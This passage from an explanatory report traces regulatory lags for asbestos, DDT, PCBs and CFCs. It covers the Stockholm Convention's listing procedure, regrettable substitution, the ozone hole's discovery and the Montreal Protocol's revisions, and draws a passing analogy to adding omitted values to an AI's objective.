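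Industry groups sued because they thought the rule was too strict, and unions and health groups sued because they thought it was too weak. The court paused the case in February 2025 so that the EPA's new leadership could review the rule. In June the agency announced that it would spend about 30 months reconsidering the ban, including whether permanent workplace protections could replace it. A lawyer for the industry explained in Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* that companies still had to comply in the meantime. E&E News' *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* reports that the EPA was defending the rule before the judges a year later.

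On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the asbestos ban. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026) held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that none of the challengers had shown standing, the concrete injury a party needs to sue. The lawyer Jon Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that this is the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal, and that it does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

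The ban's legality is still uncertain because the judges did not consider whether the EPA had acted lawfully. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down the agency's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. That decision could disrupt chemical regulation as much as the 1991 ruling did, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*.

Elsewhere, companies still mine and sell asbestos. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) lists China, India, Russia and parts of Southeast Asia among the places that produce or use it, and the British Safety Council's *Climate change* adds Brazil as a mining country. By 2026, the worldwide regulatory lag since Deane's report had reached 128 years.

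## DDT, PCBs and the Stockholm Convention

Asbestos diseases were hard to trace because they appeared decades after people breathed the dust. Harm from the insecticide DDT and the industrial oils called PCBs was also hard to trace, partly because much of it occurred far from where the chemicals were used, in animals that nobody had sprayed and in people who had never handled either product.

### From water to bird

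DDT barely dissolves in water but dissolves readily in fat, and living things break it down very slowly. The human body takes more than four years to eliminate half of its DDT, according to van den Berg's *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* (2009). An animal therefore retains much of the DDT in its food after using the food for energy.

Suppose an animal eats a fraction f of its own weight each day, absorbs nearly all the DDT in its food and takes h days to lose half of what it carries. Its concentration eventually levels off at about

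1.44 × f × h

times the concentration in its food. A bird that eats a fifth of its weight in fish each day and takes 45 days to lose half its DDT ends up with 13 times the concentration in the fish. The same thing then happens to whatever eats the bird.

In 1967 George Woodwell and colleagues published measurements from a salt marsh on Long Island, New York, where mosquito-control crews had sprayed DDT for about twenty years.

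| Sample | DDT and its breakdown products, parts per million | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.00005 | – |
| Plankton | 0.04 | 800 |
| Silverside minnow | 0.23 | 6 |
| Needlefish | 2.07 | 9 |
| Cormorant | 26.4 | 13 |

The concentration of DDT in the cormorant was about half a million times that in the water. The first and largest increase occurs when plankton absorb DDT, mostly directly from the water, while later increases come mainly from feeding. This food chain had the largest overall increase in the marsh. Terns there had only about 4 parts per million, and nobody knew exactly what each bird had eaten. Still, an inspector who tested only the water would have found one part DDT in 20 billion and might reasonably have called it clean.

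DDT also evaporates in warm places and settles in cold ones, so it gradually collects toward the poles. People in the Arctic eat seals, whales and fish from the top of long food chains. *Revisiting old lessons from classic literature on persistent global pollutants* (Martin, 2021) points out that the most heavily exposed people there had enjoyed few of the benefits of these chemicals. The harm to them was an externality in the strict sense.

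### The early cautions and *Silent Spring*

Armies used DDT against lice and mosquitoes in the Second World War, and it went on general sale in the United States in 1945. Scientists urged caution almost immediately. That year, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration reported that DDT accumulated in the fat of dogs and passed into their milk. In 1946 Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins of the US Fish and Wildlife Service described trials in which spraying killed birds and fish, and advised using less than 2 pounds an acre to protect birds and less than 0.2 pounds to protect fish.

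Their advice dealt with the immediate effects of a single spraying. A farmer could follow it every year and still have DDT build up in the soil and in the animals that fed there. By 1945 scientists knew that DDT stayed in fat, but they had not yet worked out what this meant for food chains.

The biologist Rachel Carson brought the evidence together for the public in *Silent Spring* (1962). She described robins that died after eating earthworms from beneath elms sprayed with DDT. At Clear Lake in California, officials had killed gnats with DDD, a close relative of DDT, at about one part to 50 million parts of water. Grebes on the lake died, and their fat contained up to 1,600 parts per million, about 80,000 times the concentration in the water. Carson also argued that these chemicals might cause cancer in people, though the evidence for this was weaker.

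Rachel Carson objected to people spraying pesticides indiscriminately with little idea of the consequences, but she did not ask for an end to all pesticides. She warned that insects, including the mosquitoes that carry malaria, were becoming resistant. She also worried about how quickly new chemicals were entering use. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* (Scheringer, Arp and Cousins, 2026) quotes her figure of almost 500 a year in the United States alone.

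Chemical companies attacked the book, but President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported it in a May 1963 report. They acknowledged that pesticides had benefited farming and public health, and recommended that the government aim to eliminate the persistent toxic ones. They also pointed out a loophole that let a manufacturer keep selling a pesticide "under protest" after officials had refused to register it. Congress closed the loophole in 1964, but farmers continued to use DDT.

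### Thin eggshells and the American cancellation

Derek Ratcliffe, a British government biologist, had been finding broken eggs in the nests of peregrine falcons since the early 1950s. To learn whether the shells had changed, he measured eggs in private and museum collections, which were labeled with the date and place. Collectors had emptied the eggs, so he could estimate a shell's thickness without breaking it, using its weight divided by its length times its breadth. In 1967 he reported that peregrine shells had become about a fifth lighter for their size, and that the change had begun abruptly around 1947.

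Like Patterson's estimate of natural lead, the old eggs provided a pre-exposure baseline. The timing pointed to DDT, which had just come into general use, but did not prove that DDT was responsible. Stronger evidence came in 1969, when American researchers fed mallards DDE, the main breakdown product of DDT, and the ducks laid eggs with thinner shells that cracked more often. Chickens, the most convenient birds to test, are much less sensitive, so a test on them could have missed the effect.

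DDT was one of several pesticides that harmed birds. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci attribute much of the decline in peregrines to aldrin, dieldrin and heptachlor, which farmers used to protect seed. These chemicals reached lethal concentrations in birds of prey and also killed many seed-eating birds.

An environmental group sued to make the EPA act on DDT. After seven months of hearings, the official who ran them concluded that the remaining uses should continue. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him in June 1972 and canceled nearly all uses on crops, effective at the end of the year. Counting from Cottam and Higgins (1946), the regulatory lag for American farms was 26 years.

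By then American farmers were already giving up DDT. According to EPA figures, domestic use peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959 and had fallen below 12 million by the time of the order. Pests had become resistant, and other insecticides were available. As with leaded gasoline, the restriction came when the product was already becoming less useful, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the health and wildlife evidence caused.

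### Did restricting DDT cost lives?

Some critics charge that restrictions on DDT caused millions of deaths from malaria. DDT had saved many lives. According to *Impact of IRS*, the worldwide eradication campaign of 1955–1969, in which crews sprayed DDT inside houses, eliminated malaria from 37 countries. In India, the spraying also nearly eliminated visceral leishmaniasis, a disease that sand flies carry. Outbreaks occurred after the malaria spraying stopped.

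South Africa provides some of the best evidence for the charge. In 1996, partly for environmental reasons, it replaced DDT with pyrethroids, a newer group of insecticides. *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that could survive pyrethroids, then returned. Reported malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government went back to DDT and cases fell sharply, although better drugs arrived at about the same time. The government later told parliament, in an answer that People's Assembly reproduces, that it still needed DDT because of this mosquito's resistance.

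Defenders of the restrictions reply that the bans covered farming and left disease control alone. The American order of 1972 exempted public health. *Insecticide resistance in malaria-transmitting mosquitoes in Zimbabwe* reports that Zimbabwe banned DDT on farms the same year but kept it for disease control. The malaria eradication campaign had already ended in 1969, so the American order cannot explain its failure. Sri Lanka stopped spraying in 1964 because malaria had almost disappeared, not because of an environmental ban. It had recorded 17 cases the year before, but had more than half a million in an epidemic at the end of the decade.

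Scientists have reported resistance to DDT in more than 50 species of *Anopheles*, the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. A 1962 World Health Organization study, quoted in *Net Loss?*, attributed resistance in some areas "mainly, and in some places entirely" to farm insecticides. If so, keeping DDT off crops helped it stay effective against mosquitoes in houses.

*Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control*, however, finds little evidence that resistance caused the malaria eradication campaign to fail in Africa. DDT also repels and irritates mosquitoes, so those that survive contact with it may still avoid a sprayed wall. For this reason, van den Berg cautions that resistance in a laboratory test doesn't always mean that spraying has stopped working. One genetic mutation protects mosquitoes against both DDT and pyrethroids, so a country where one stops working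 may find the other less useful as well.

Critics also argue that a legal exemption does little good if aid donors won't pay for spraying. This argument is stronger than the claim that DDT was banned worldwide, which it never was. Environmental pressure led some governments to give up DDT before they had a dependable replacement, and South Africans suffered as a result. Nobody has reliably counted the deaths this caused worldwide, and estimates in the millions usually assume that DDT would have remained as effective as it was in the 1950s.

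DDT also poses risks to the people it protects. Bouwman, van den Berg and Kylin (2011), in *DDT and Malaria Prevention*, accept that it has saved many lives, but they argue that indoor spraying cannot be called safe without qualification, because residents and sprayers absorb a lot of DDT. Early studies have linked this exposure to poorer semen quality. In this case, regulators had to decide on each use separately to add a new value to the rules without sacrificing the old one.

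The use of DDT for disease control fell by 30% between 2001 and 2014, to 3,772 metric tons a year, according to *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* (van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen, 2017). *DDT* (2025), a review in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, reports that only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe still used it by 2023.

### PCBs

PCBs barely conduct electricity and do not burn easily, so manufacturers used them to insulate and cool transformers and other electrical equipment. PCBs were also added to paint, sealants, plastics and carbonless copy paper, from which they escape more easily. Production began in 1929, and Weber (2025) estimates that it totaled about 1.3 million metric tons by 1990.

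Workers who handled PCBs in the 1930s developed chloracne, a severe and disfiguring skin disease. Some who worked with mixtures of PCBs and related chemicals died of liver damage. In 1937 Cecil Drinker of Harvard reported similar damage in rats. Because the workers had breathed mixtures, it was hard to tell how much of their illness PCBs had caused. Everyone involved treated the problem as one of factory ventilation, and no one was looking for PCBs outdoors.

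In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen discovered by accident that PCBs had spread through Swedish wildlife. He was measuring DDT in animals when his instruments kept detecting unknown substances. These could not be traces of DDT, because they also appeared in museum specimens from before DDT was in general use. Identifying them was slow because Jensen lacked pure samples for comparison and the laboratory was contaminated. New equipment eventually let him show that they were PCBs.

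Two years later, PCBs leaked from heating pipes into rice bran oil at a factory in western Japan. The first victims were several hundred thousand chickens, which died early in 1968 from feed made with a by-product of the oil, but health officials did not stop people from eating the oil. Suvorov and Takser (2008), in *Facing the Challenge of Data Transfer from Animal Models to Humans*, put the number of people affected by Yusho, as the disease became known, at over 14,000. They had skin and eye lesions, fatigue and weakened immunity. Heating had turned some of the PCBs into more toxic compounds called dibenzofurans, so Yusho is poor evidence about ordinary exposure, but it drew widespread attention to PCBs.

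Sweden restricted PCBs by law in 1972, only six years after Jensen's discovery. In the United States, Congress singled out PCBs in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, so the EPA did not have to show that a ban was the least burdensome remedy, a test its asbestos rule later failed. The ban on making PCBs took effect in 1979. But both countries allowed existing sealed equipment to stay in service, including transformers, which can last for decades.

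Officials then paid too little attention to PCBs. According to *Environmental chemistry and ecotoxicology*, government authorities assumed for more than twenty years that no significant emissions remained, although substantial emissions continued.

In 1972, Jensen noted that scientists had discovered both PCB and mercury contamination by accident, and he urged authorities to fund a systematic, unbiased search for pollutants. Martin argues that no such coordinated search existed almost fifty years later, even though modern instruments can detect chemicals that nobody has thought to look for.

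### A standing procedure for adding chemicals

National bans could not protect the Arctic from chemicals that other countries still used. In May 2001 governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, which took effect in May 2004. The treaty began with twelve pollutants, among them DDT and PCBs, and set out how members could add more. This permanent procedure for adding pollutants is analogous to one for adding values omitted from an AI's objective.

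1. **Screening.** A member government nominates a chemical, and a committee of 31 experts checks it against fixed criteria. For persistence, the chemical should have a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil or sediment. For build-up in living things, its concentration in aquatic animals should be more than 5,000 times that in the water. The committee can also accept other evidence on both points, and it looks for signs that the chemical travels far and does harm.
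2. **Risk profile.** The committee decides whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause enough harm to justify global action. A lack of full scientific certainty cannot block the proposal.
3. **Management evaluation.** The committee compares possible controls, including their costs and the available substitutes.
4. **Listing.** A conference of all members, which normally meets every two years, decides whether to eliminate the chemical, restrict it or reduce its accidental production. It can grant exemptions for particular uses.
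5. **Entry into force.** The listing becomes binding one year after the United Nations formally notifies members, except for those that opt out. Some members have chosen to be bound only by listings they actively accept.

Scheringer and colleagues note that the numerical criteria reflect the properties of chemicals like DDT and PCBs. They don't fit every hazard equally well. PFAS, for instance, tend to bind to proteins instead of dissolving in fat, although members have listed several of them. Even DDT is borderline in some places. Its half-life is up to 15 years in temperate soil but only three to seven months in tropical soil, so a committee with only tropical data might have doubted that it was persistent.

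If members of the Stockholm Convention can't reach consensus, three-quarters of those voting can add a chemical. A country that objects can opt out, but it can't block the listing for the others. The Rotterdam Convention, a sister treaty under which exporters need an importing country's informed consent, doesn't allow a vote on new listings. Its members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile asbestos met the criteria, yet six countries were still blocking its listing in 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

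The United States has never joined the Stockholm Convention. The Hill's *Nations lag on global commitments to eliminate hazardous PCB compounds* reports that the State Department attributes this to the country's lack of legal authority to carry out all the treaty's provisions.

### How long a listing takes

| Chemical | Main use | Nominated | Listed | In force | Years from nomination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
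| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | Metalworking fluids, plastics | 2006 | 2017 | 2018 | 12 |
| HBCD | Flame retardant in insulation foam | 2008 | 2013 | 2014 | 6 |
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins | Plastics, metalworking fluids | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 | 5 |

The committee took ten years to review the short-chain paraffins, partly because industry used them in so many products. It reviewed most of the others faster. After the committee recommended listing the medium-chain paraffins in September 2024, members took only eight months to list them. The United Nations sent formal notice on December 16, 2025, so the listing binds members from December 16, 2026 unless they opt out.

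These intervals start with the nomination, so they leave out the years a chemical was in use before anyone nominated it. They also end before all use has stopped. Members may continue to use medium-chain paraffins in certain spare parts, ammunition coatings and other products until 2041, twenty years after the nomination.

In 2025 members also listed long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, which belong to the PFAS group, and the insecticide chlorpyrifos. Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reports 22 exemptions for chlorpyrifos. Some cover a particular pest on a particular crop, such as termites on barley, while others cover locusts, cattle ticks and termites in building foundations. Some delegates objected that governments were asking the conference for exemptions the expert committee had never examined. Others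 replied that they had no proven alternative and had to protect their food supply.

Members can also loosen a listing. In 2023 they agreed to eliminate UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight. The committee had expected aircraft makers to replace it before the listing took effect, but the makers did not. Several countries opted out because they were waiting for aircraft that contained it. At Ethiopia's request, the 2025 conference reopened the listing and allowed the aircraft uses until the end of 2030. No one had done this before. The quantities are small and grounding aircraft would have been strange, but delegates feared that companies would now have less reason to supply information before a decision. They strongly urged one another not to use the procedure this way again.

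The Stockholm Convention had been in effect for nineteen years before its members agreed, in 2023, on a way to deal with countries that break its rules.

### The PCB deadlines of 2025 and 2028

The treaty gave members until 2025 to take PCBs out of use in equipment and until 2028 to manage the waste safely. For the first goal, however, it asks only for "determined efforts" to identify, label and remove the equipment. In April 2025, Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that both goals seemed out of reach. The UN Environment Programme estimated that only 30% of countries were on track.

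About 14 million metric tons of contaminated equipment and oil still need treatment, according to *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food*. This figure is more than ten times the amount of PCBs ever made because it includes transformer metal and other oil that PCBs have contaminated. *A Review of Polychlorinated Biphenyls (PCBs) Pollution in the Air* puts the remainder at 17 million tons and the amount eliminated by 2015 at only 3 million. Even if members had eliminated all 3 million tons in the eleven years after the treaty took effect, the rest would take about another 60 years at that pace.

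Money is the main obstacle. Treatment costs $1,000–5,000 a ton, or $14–70 billion for the lower estimate of the stock, while the international fund that supports the work had less than $1 billion in one recent funding round for all persistent pollutants. The Hill reports that 42% of members also didn't know the amount and location of their PCBs. In some places, often in countries that manufactured no PCBs, people reuse the oil in skin creams and for welding, and scrap dealers break up old transformers for the metal.

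### Regrettable substitution

A manufacturer that can no longer use a chemical still needs something else to do the same job. Replacing it with a similar chemical that later proves harmful too is called regrettable substitution. This happens easily because the property that makes a chemical useful is often the one that makes it harmful. A flame retardant in a television has to last as long as the television, and a compound that stays intact inside plastic for twenty years may also stay intact in a river or a body.

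PCBs had several uses, including as flame retardants. PBDEs, a group of brominated flame retardants with a similar structure, went on sale in 1965, before any country had restricted PCBs. PBDEs did not directly replace PCBs in every product, and companies may not have adopted them to avoid a ban, but they met much of the growing demand for flame retardants while regulators were dealing with PCBs.

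Chemists first detected PBDEs in the environment in 1979. Concentrations in people then doubled about every five years. The European Union banned two of the three commercial mixtures in 2004 and the third by 2008. Suvorov and Takser observe that more than forty years had passed since production began, nearly as long as the fifty or so for PCBs, despite enormous advances in toxicology. In Germany, infants' intake of PCBs and similar chlorinated pollutants from breast milk fell five- to tenfold between 1985 and 2003, as Martin reports, while the concentration of PBDEs in human milk nearly doubled between 1992 and 2002. A regulator who measured only PCBs would have missed that increase.

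Animal tests gave little early warning. By May 2008, Suvorov and Takser could find only 59 papers on the health effects of PBDEs in controlled animal experiments, compared with 748 for PCBs. About a third of all the experiments used mice. A mouse eliminates half its dose of one common PBDE in 23 days, whereas a person takes an estimated 664, so the same daily dose builds up far more in people. The experiments also used doses several orders of magnitude above ordinary human exposure, and low doses sometimes have different kinds of effects from high ones.

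The pattern has since repeated within the treaty's own lists. Industry used medium-chain paraffins as a substitute for short-chain ones, and members have now listed both. Many American farmers who gave up DDT turned to organophosphates, the family that includes chlorpyrifos. These break down faster than DDT but are much more poisonous to the people who spray them. Recycling old plastic also carries its PBDEs into new products, and in 2025 members urged countries that still allow this to stop by 2030.

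Scheringer and colleagues recommend phasing out whole classes of chemicals and avoiding persistent ones wherever possible, even when they don't appear especially toxic. This would remove the incentive to replace a listed chemical with its nearest unlisted relative. It would also ban some harmless chemicals, since members of the same family can differ greatly, as the vulture-safe drug meloxicam shows. The argument for treating persistent chemicals differently is that they remain in the environment after people stop using them, whereas a mistake with a short-lived chemical largely ends when its use does.

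## CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Governments brought CFCs under control faster than any other pollutant that has spread around the world. Scientists first warned about them in 1974, and by 1996 the richer countries had ended nearly all new production for their own use. The earlier cases gave no reason to expect this, since CFCs are about as hard to break down as PCBs and had more everyday uses.

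### How a stable gas destroys ozone

Early refrigerators ran on gases that could burn, corrode metal or poison people. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley, the engineer who developed leaded gasoline, helped develop CFCs as a safe replacement. They don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, the Freon brand had 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938, and by 1968 people were buying 2.3 billion CFC-powered aerosol cans a year. CFCs did very well on every test that refrigerator makers and safety inspectors applied, but none of those tests covered what happened to the gas after it escaped.

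Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked this out in a paper published in June 1974. They were concerned about ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. A small amount of it in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometers up, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland described the damage in four steps.

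1. CFCs build up in the lower atmosphere. They barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't remove them. Sunlight there doesn't break them down either, because ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 290 nanometers hardly reaches the ground, as Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, shows.
2. Air currents slowly carry the gas to heights of 20–40 kilometers. Harsher ultraviolet light, at about 175–220 nanometers, splits off a chlorine atom.
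3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom acts as a catalyst, so it comes out of the reaction unchanged and can destroy another ozone molecule. The cycle pauses if the chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, but other reactions can free the chlorine again. The cycle ends only when the chlorine drifts back down and rain removes it. One atom can destroy ozone for up to two years, according to CHISE's *Ozone depletion*.

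Molina and Rowland also estimated how much worse the problem would become. In the early 1970s the atmosphere held about five years' worth of CFC production, and they calculated that a CFC molecule lasts 40 to 150 years. If emissions stayed constant, the gas would accumulate until as much broke down each year as was released. The atmosphere would then hold 40 to 150 years' worth of production, roughly 10 to 30 times the early 1970s level. They warned that any ozone loss would keep growing for some time after emissions were cut, because CFCs take years to rise.

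### Restrictions before anyone had measured a loss

The warning reached other scientists quickly. In his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), Rowland recalls lecturing on the problem in Stockholm in April 1974, two months before the paper appeared. He had sent a draft to Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who later shared the Nobel Prize with him and Molina.

Sweden banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and the United States, Canada, Norway and Denmark soon did the same, although nobody had yet detected any ozone loss due to CFCs. As Physics Today pointed out in 1995, the American ban was a precaution, and it covered a use for which substitutes were available. Deodorant makers could switch to another propellant or a pump. The ban did not cover refrigerators, whose makers had no such easy choice. World CFC production stayed at about a million tons a year from 1974 to 1990 because growth in other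 uses offset the decline in sprays.

The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly revised its estimate of the eventual loss of ozone, from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, because chemists were measuring reaction rates more accurately and adding reactions to their models. As the estimates fell, pressure to act eased. The EPA had proposed a limit on all American CFC production in 1980 but let the proposal lapse, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes.

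By the mid-1980s, scientists expected total ozone to fall by only about 1% a decade, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018). Ozone varies so much naturally that detecting this decline would have taken a decade or longer. Scientists had lowered their estimates through honest work, but the models had a gap that Molina and Rowland had pointed out at the start. Molina and Rowland's calculations included only reactions between gases, and they wrote that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere.

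### The hole over Antarctica

British scientists had measured ozone at Halley, a research station in Antarctica, since the 1950s. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported that spring ozone there had fallen sharply. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* puts the loss by 1984 at about a third compared with earlier decades, while Physics Today puts it at nearly half since the early 1970s. Both figures far exceeded the models' predictions. Farman and colleagues pointed out that some of those models represented conditions at a single latitude, 30 degrees north, and that people had often accepted the results as global estimates by default.

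Scientists took about two more years to identify the main cause. *The Ozone Hole* (Crutzen, 2004) explains that most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't react with each other as gases. But when polar winter temperatures fall below about −80°C, particles of nitric acid and ice form, and the two compounds react on their surfaces to release chlorine gas. In spring, sunlight splits this gas into chlorine atoms. Winds circling the pole hold the air in place while more chlorine sinks in from above, and within a few weeks the chlorine destroys almost all the ozone at heights of 14–22 kilometers.

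This process also speeds up as chlorine accumulates. It depends on pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules meeting, so the rate of ozone loss rises with the square of their concentration. Crutzen notes that the concentration grew by more than 4% a year for a long time, which made the loss grow by about 8% a year. The stratosphere eventually held about six times its natural amount of chlorine, so this process destroyed ozone 36 times as fast as before the industry began.

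Five conditions had to coincide to produce the ozone hole, and Crutzen is not surprised that nobody predicted it. He concludes that measurements are critically important. Bhartia and McPeters report that Shigeru Chubachi had also presented unusually low readings from a Japanese station in Antarctica at a 1984 conference, but few people noticed.

### Did NASA's software discard the evidence?

The dated records don't support the popular story that NASA would have found the ozone hole first if its software had not thrown away the low readings. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, gives a version of the story in which scientists had instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

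Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. A reading of 300 means that the ozone overhead would form a layer 3 millimeters thick at ground-level pressure and temperature. NASA's software flagged any reading below 180 as possibly wrong, but kept it. Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's ozone processing team, described the events in a letter reproduced in Pukelsheim's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). In mid-1984, when his team processed the readings from October 1983, the number of flags jumped. As an independent check, the team used data from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300. That reading was wrong because the station's operators had used the wrong wavelengths. Halley's data would have settled the question, but the British did not send them to the international archive.

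New readings from the South Pole confirmed the satellite data in October 1984. The NASA team submitted a summary to a conference that December, five months before Farman's paper appeared. A year earlier, in October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's coauthors, had written to a NASA center to ask whether satellites had also detected the low values at Halley. Staff there forwarded the letter, but Bhartia and McPeters found no record that it reached the satellite team. The team was nearly nine months behind with its data in any case.

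Bhartia and McPeters worked on the data, so they have a stake in this version of events. The reconstruction by RealClimate (2017), a climate science site, relies partly on their statements. But other scientists published the correction to the South Pole readings in 1986, and the conference summary is on record. McPeters traces the myth to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview. The delay came from a backlog and the operators' mistake at the South Pole, and better rules for handling outliers would not have fixed either problem.

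### A treaty that revises itself

In March 1985, two months before Farman's paper, governments had signed a general agreement in Vienna to protect the ozone layer, but it set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 added limits. Its first targets were modest, and members tightened them twice within five years.

| Meeting | Target for CFCs in richer countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
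| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level, then cut by half by 1998 | Freeze on halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | Adds two chlorinated solvents |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | Ends halon production by 1994; adds HCFCs and methyl bromide |

The Protocol requires members to review its controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientific, technical and economic experts. These reviews were important because the original target, halving CFC production, was too weak. Emissions would still have been well above what the atmosphere could remove, so chlorine would have continued to build up.

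Members can change the timetable for a listed chemical through an "adjustment". If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every member six months after formal notice. No national parliament has to ratify it, and no country can opt out, whereas the Stockholm Convention allows its members to do so. Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

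Two other provisions led countries to join and stay. Members may not trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose access to most suppliers and customers. Developing countries received ten extra years to meet the targets, and help with their additional costs from a fund that members created in 1990. China and India, which had stayed out partly because of those costs, joined in 1991 and 1992. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the Protocol.

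Members used the same procedure to regulate the replacements for CFCs. Many manufacturers switched to HCFCs, which also contain chlorine but mostly break down before reaching the stratosphere. Members added HCFCs to the treaty in 1992 because they still did some damage. The next replacements, HFCs, contain no chlorine and leave the ozone layer almost unharmed, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, members adopted an amendment in Kigali that requires cuts in HFCs too, extending the ozone treaty to cover a value that its original targets omitted, the climate.

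### CFC-11 after 2012

The most serious known breach of the Protocol involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production, so the amount in the air should have fallen steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons, or 25%, and suspected new production in eastern Asia.

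Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11. In 2019 researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 worldwide emissions had returned to about their level before the breach.

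The correction took about six years, most of which passed before anyone announced a problem. National reports to the treaty's secretariat did not show the new production. Scientists found it only because they were still measuring a gas that governments believed they had dealt with. They couldn't confidently locate the rest of the increase because large parts of the world had no suitable stations. Foam made with the illegal gas will continue to leak it for decades.

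### Why the correction was fast

| Lag | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1974: Molina and Rowland publish their prediction | 1988: an international panel attributes the Antarctic loss mainly to CFCs and related chemicals | 14 |
| Decision | 1988 | 1978: countries begin to ban CFC sprays | −10 |
| Implementation | 1978 | 2010: the deadline for developing countries | 32 |
| Regulatory lag | 1974 | 2010 | 36 |

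For the richer countries, the total is 22 years. UN DESA dates scientific confidence to 1976, which would make the decision lag +2 years but leave the total unchanged. Even the full 36 years is short compared with the worldwide figures for leaded gasoline and asbestos.

One common explanation is that only a few companies made CFCs, with DuPont accounting for about a quarter of world production. This made negotiation easier, but it can't be the full explanation, since a handful of companies also made the lead additive for gasoline. The two industries differed more in their producers' incentives. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell the replacements, while lead was the Ethyl Corporation's main business.

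Substitutes also mattered, but only some were available in advance. Spray propellants were easy to replace. For refrigeration and many other uses, companies developed most of the replacements after they expected limits on CFCs. UNEP says the industry resisted at first and then changed at "lightning speed". If regulators in 1987 had waited for a proven substitute for every use, companies would have had much less reason to develop them.

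The early prediction gave scientists a possible cause before they found the damage. Researchers needed decades to discover what was killing coho salmon, but only about two years to explain the ozone hole. The prediction was wrong about where the loss would appear and how large it would be, so it was mainly useful as a hypothesis to test. Even having a useful hypothesis depended on luck, and the textbook that contains Crutzen's account credits earlier research on whether supersonic aircraft would harm the stratosphere, as well as Halley's long series of measurements.

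Sources disagree about how much the ozone hole hastened the treaty. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on the 1995 chemistry award says that the negotiations had no real urgency until 1985. Bhartia and McPeters write that plans to phase out CFCs predated the hole's discovery, which arguably did not directly influence the signing. The order of events supports a view between these two. Satellite pictures of the hole had been in the news since November 1985, but in September 1987 scientists were still debating its cause, and the aircraft measurements that largely settled the question became public only after the signing. The hole probably added urgency in Montreal, but it does much more to explain why members later moved from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out.

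American leadership is harder to separate from the other causes. The United States pressed for deep cuts while the European Community preferred a much milder limit. But a lawsuit by an environmental group had committed the EPA to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate CFCs at home, so American producers had reason to prefer a treaty that would also bind their European competitors. The threat to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty was also more serious because the United States was such a large market.

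### What delay could have cost

*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman, Oman et al., 2009) simulates a world in which governments never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Polar ozone losses last all year. Summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn more than double in northern midlatitudes by 2060.

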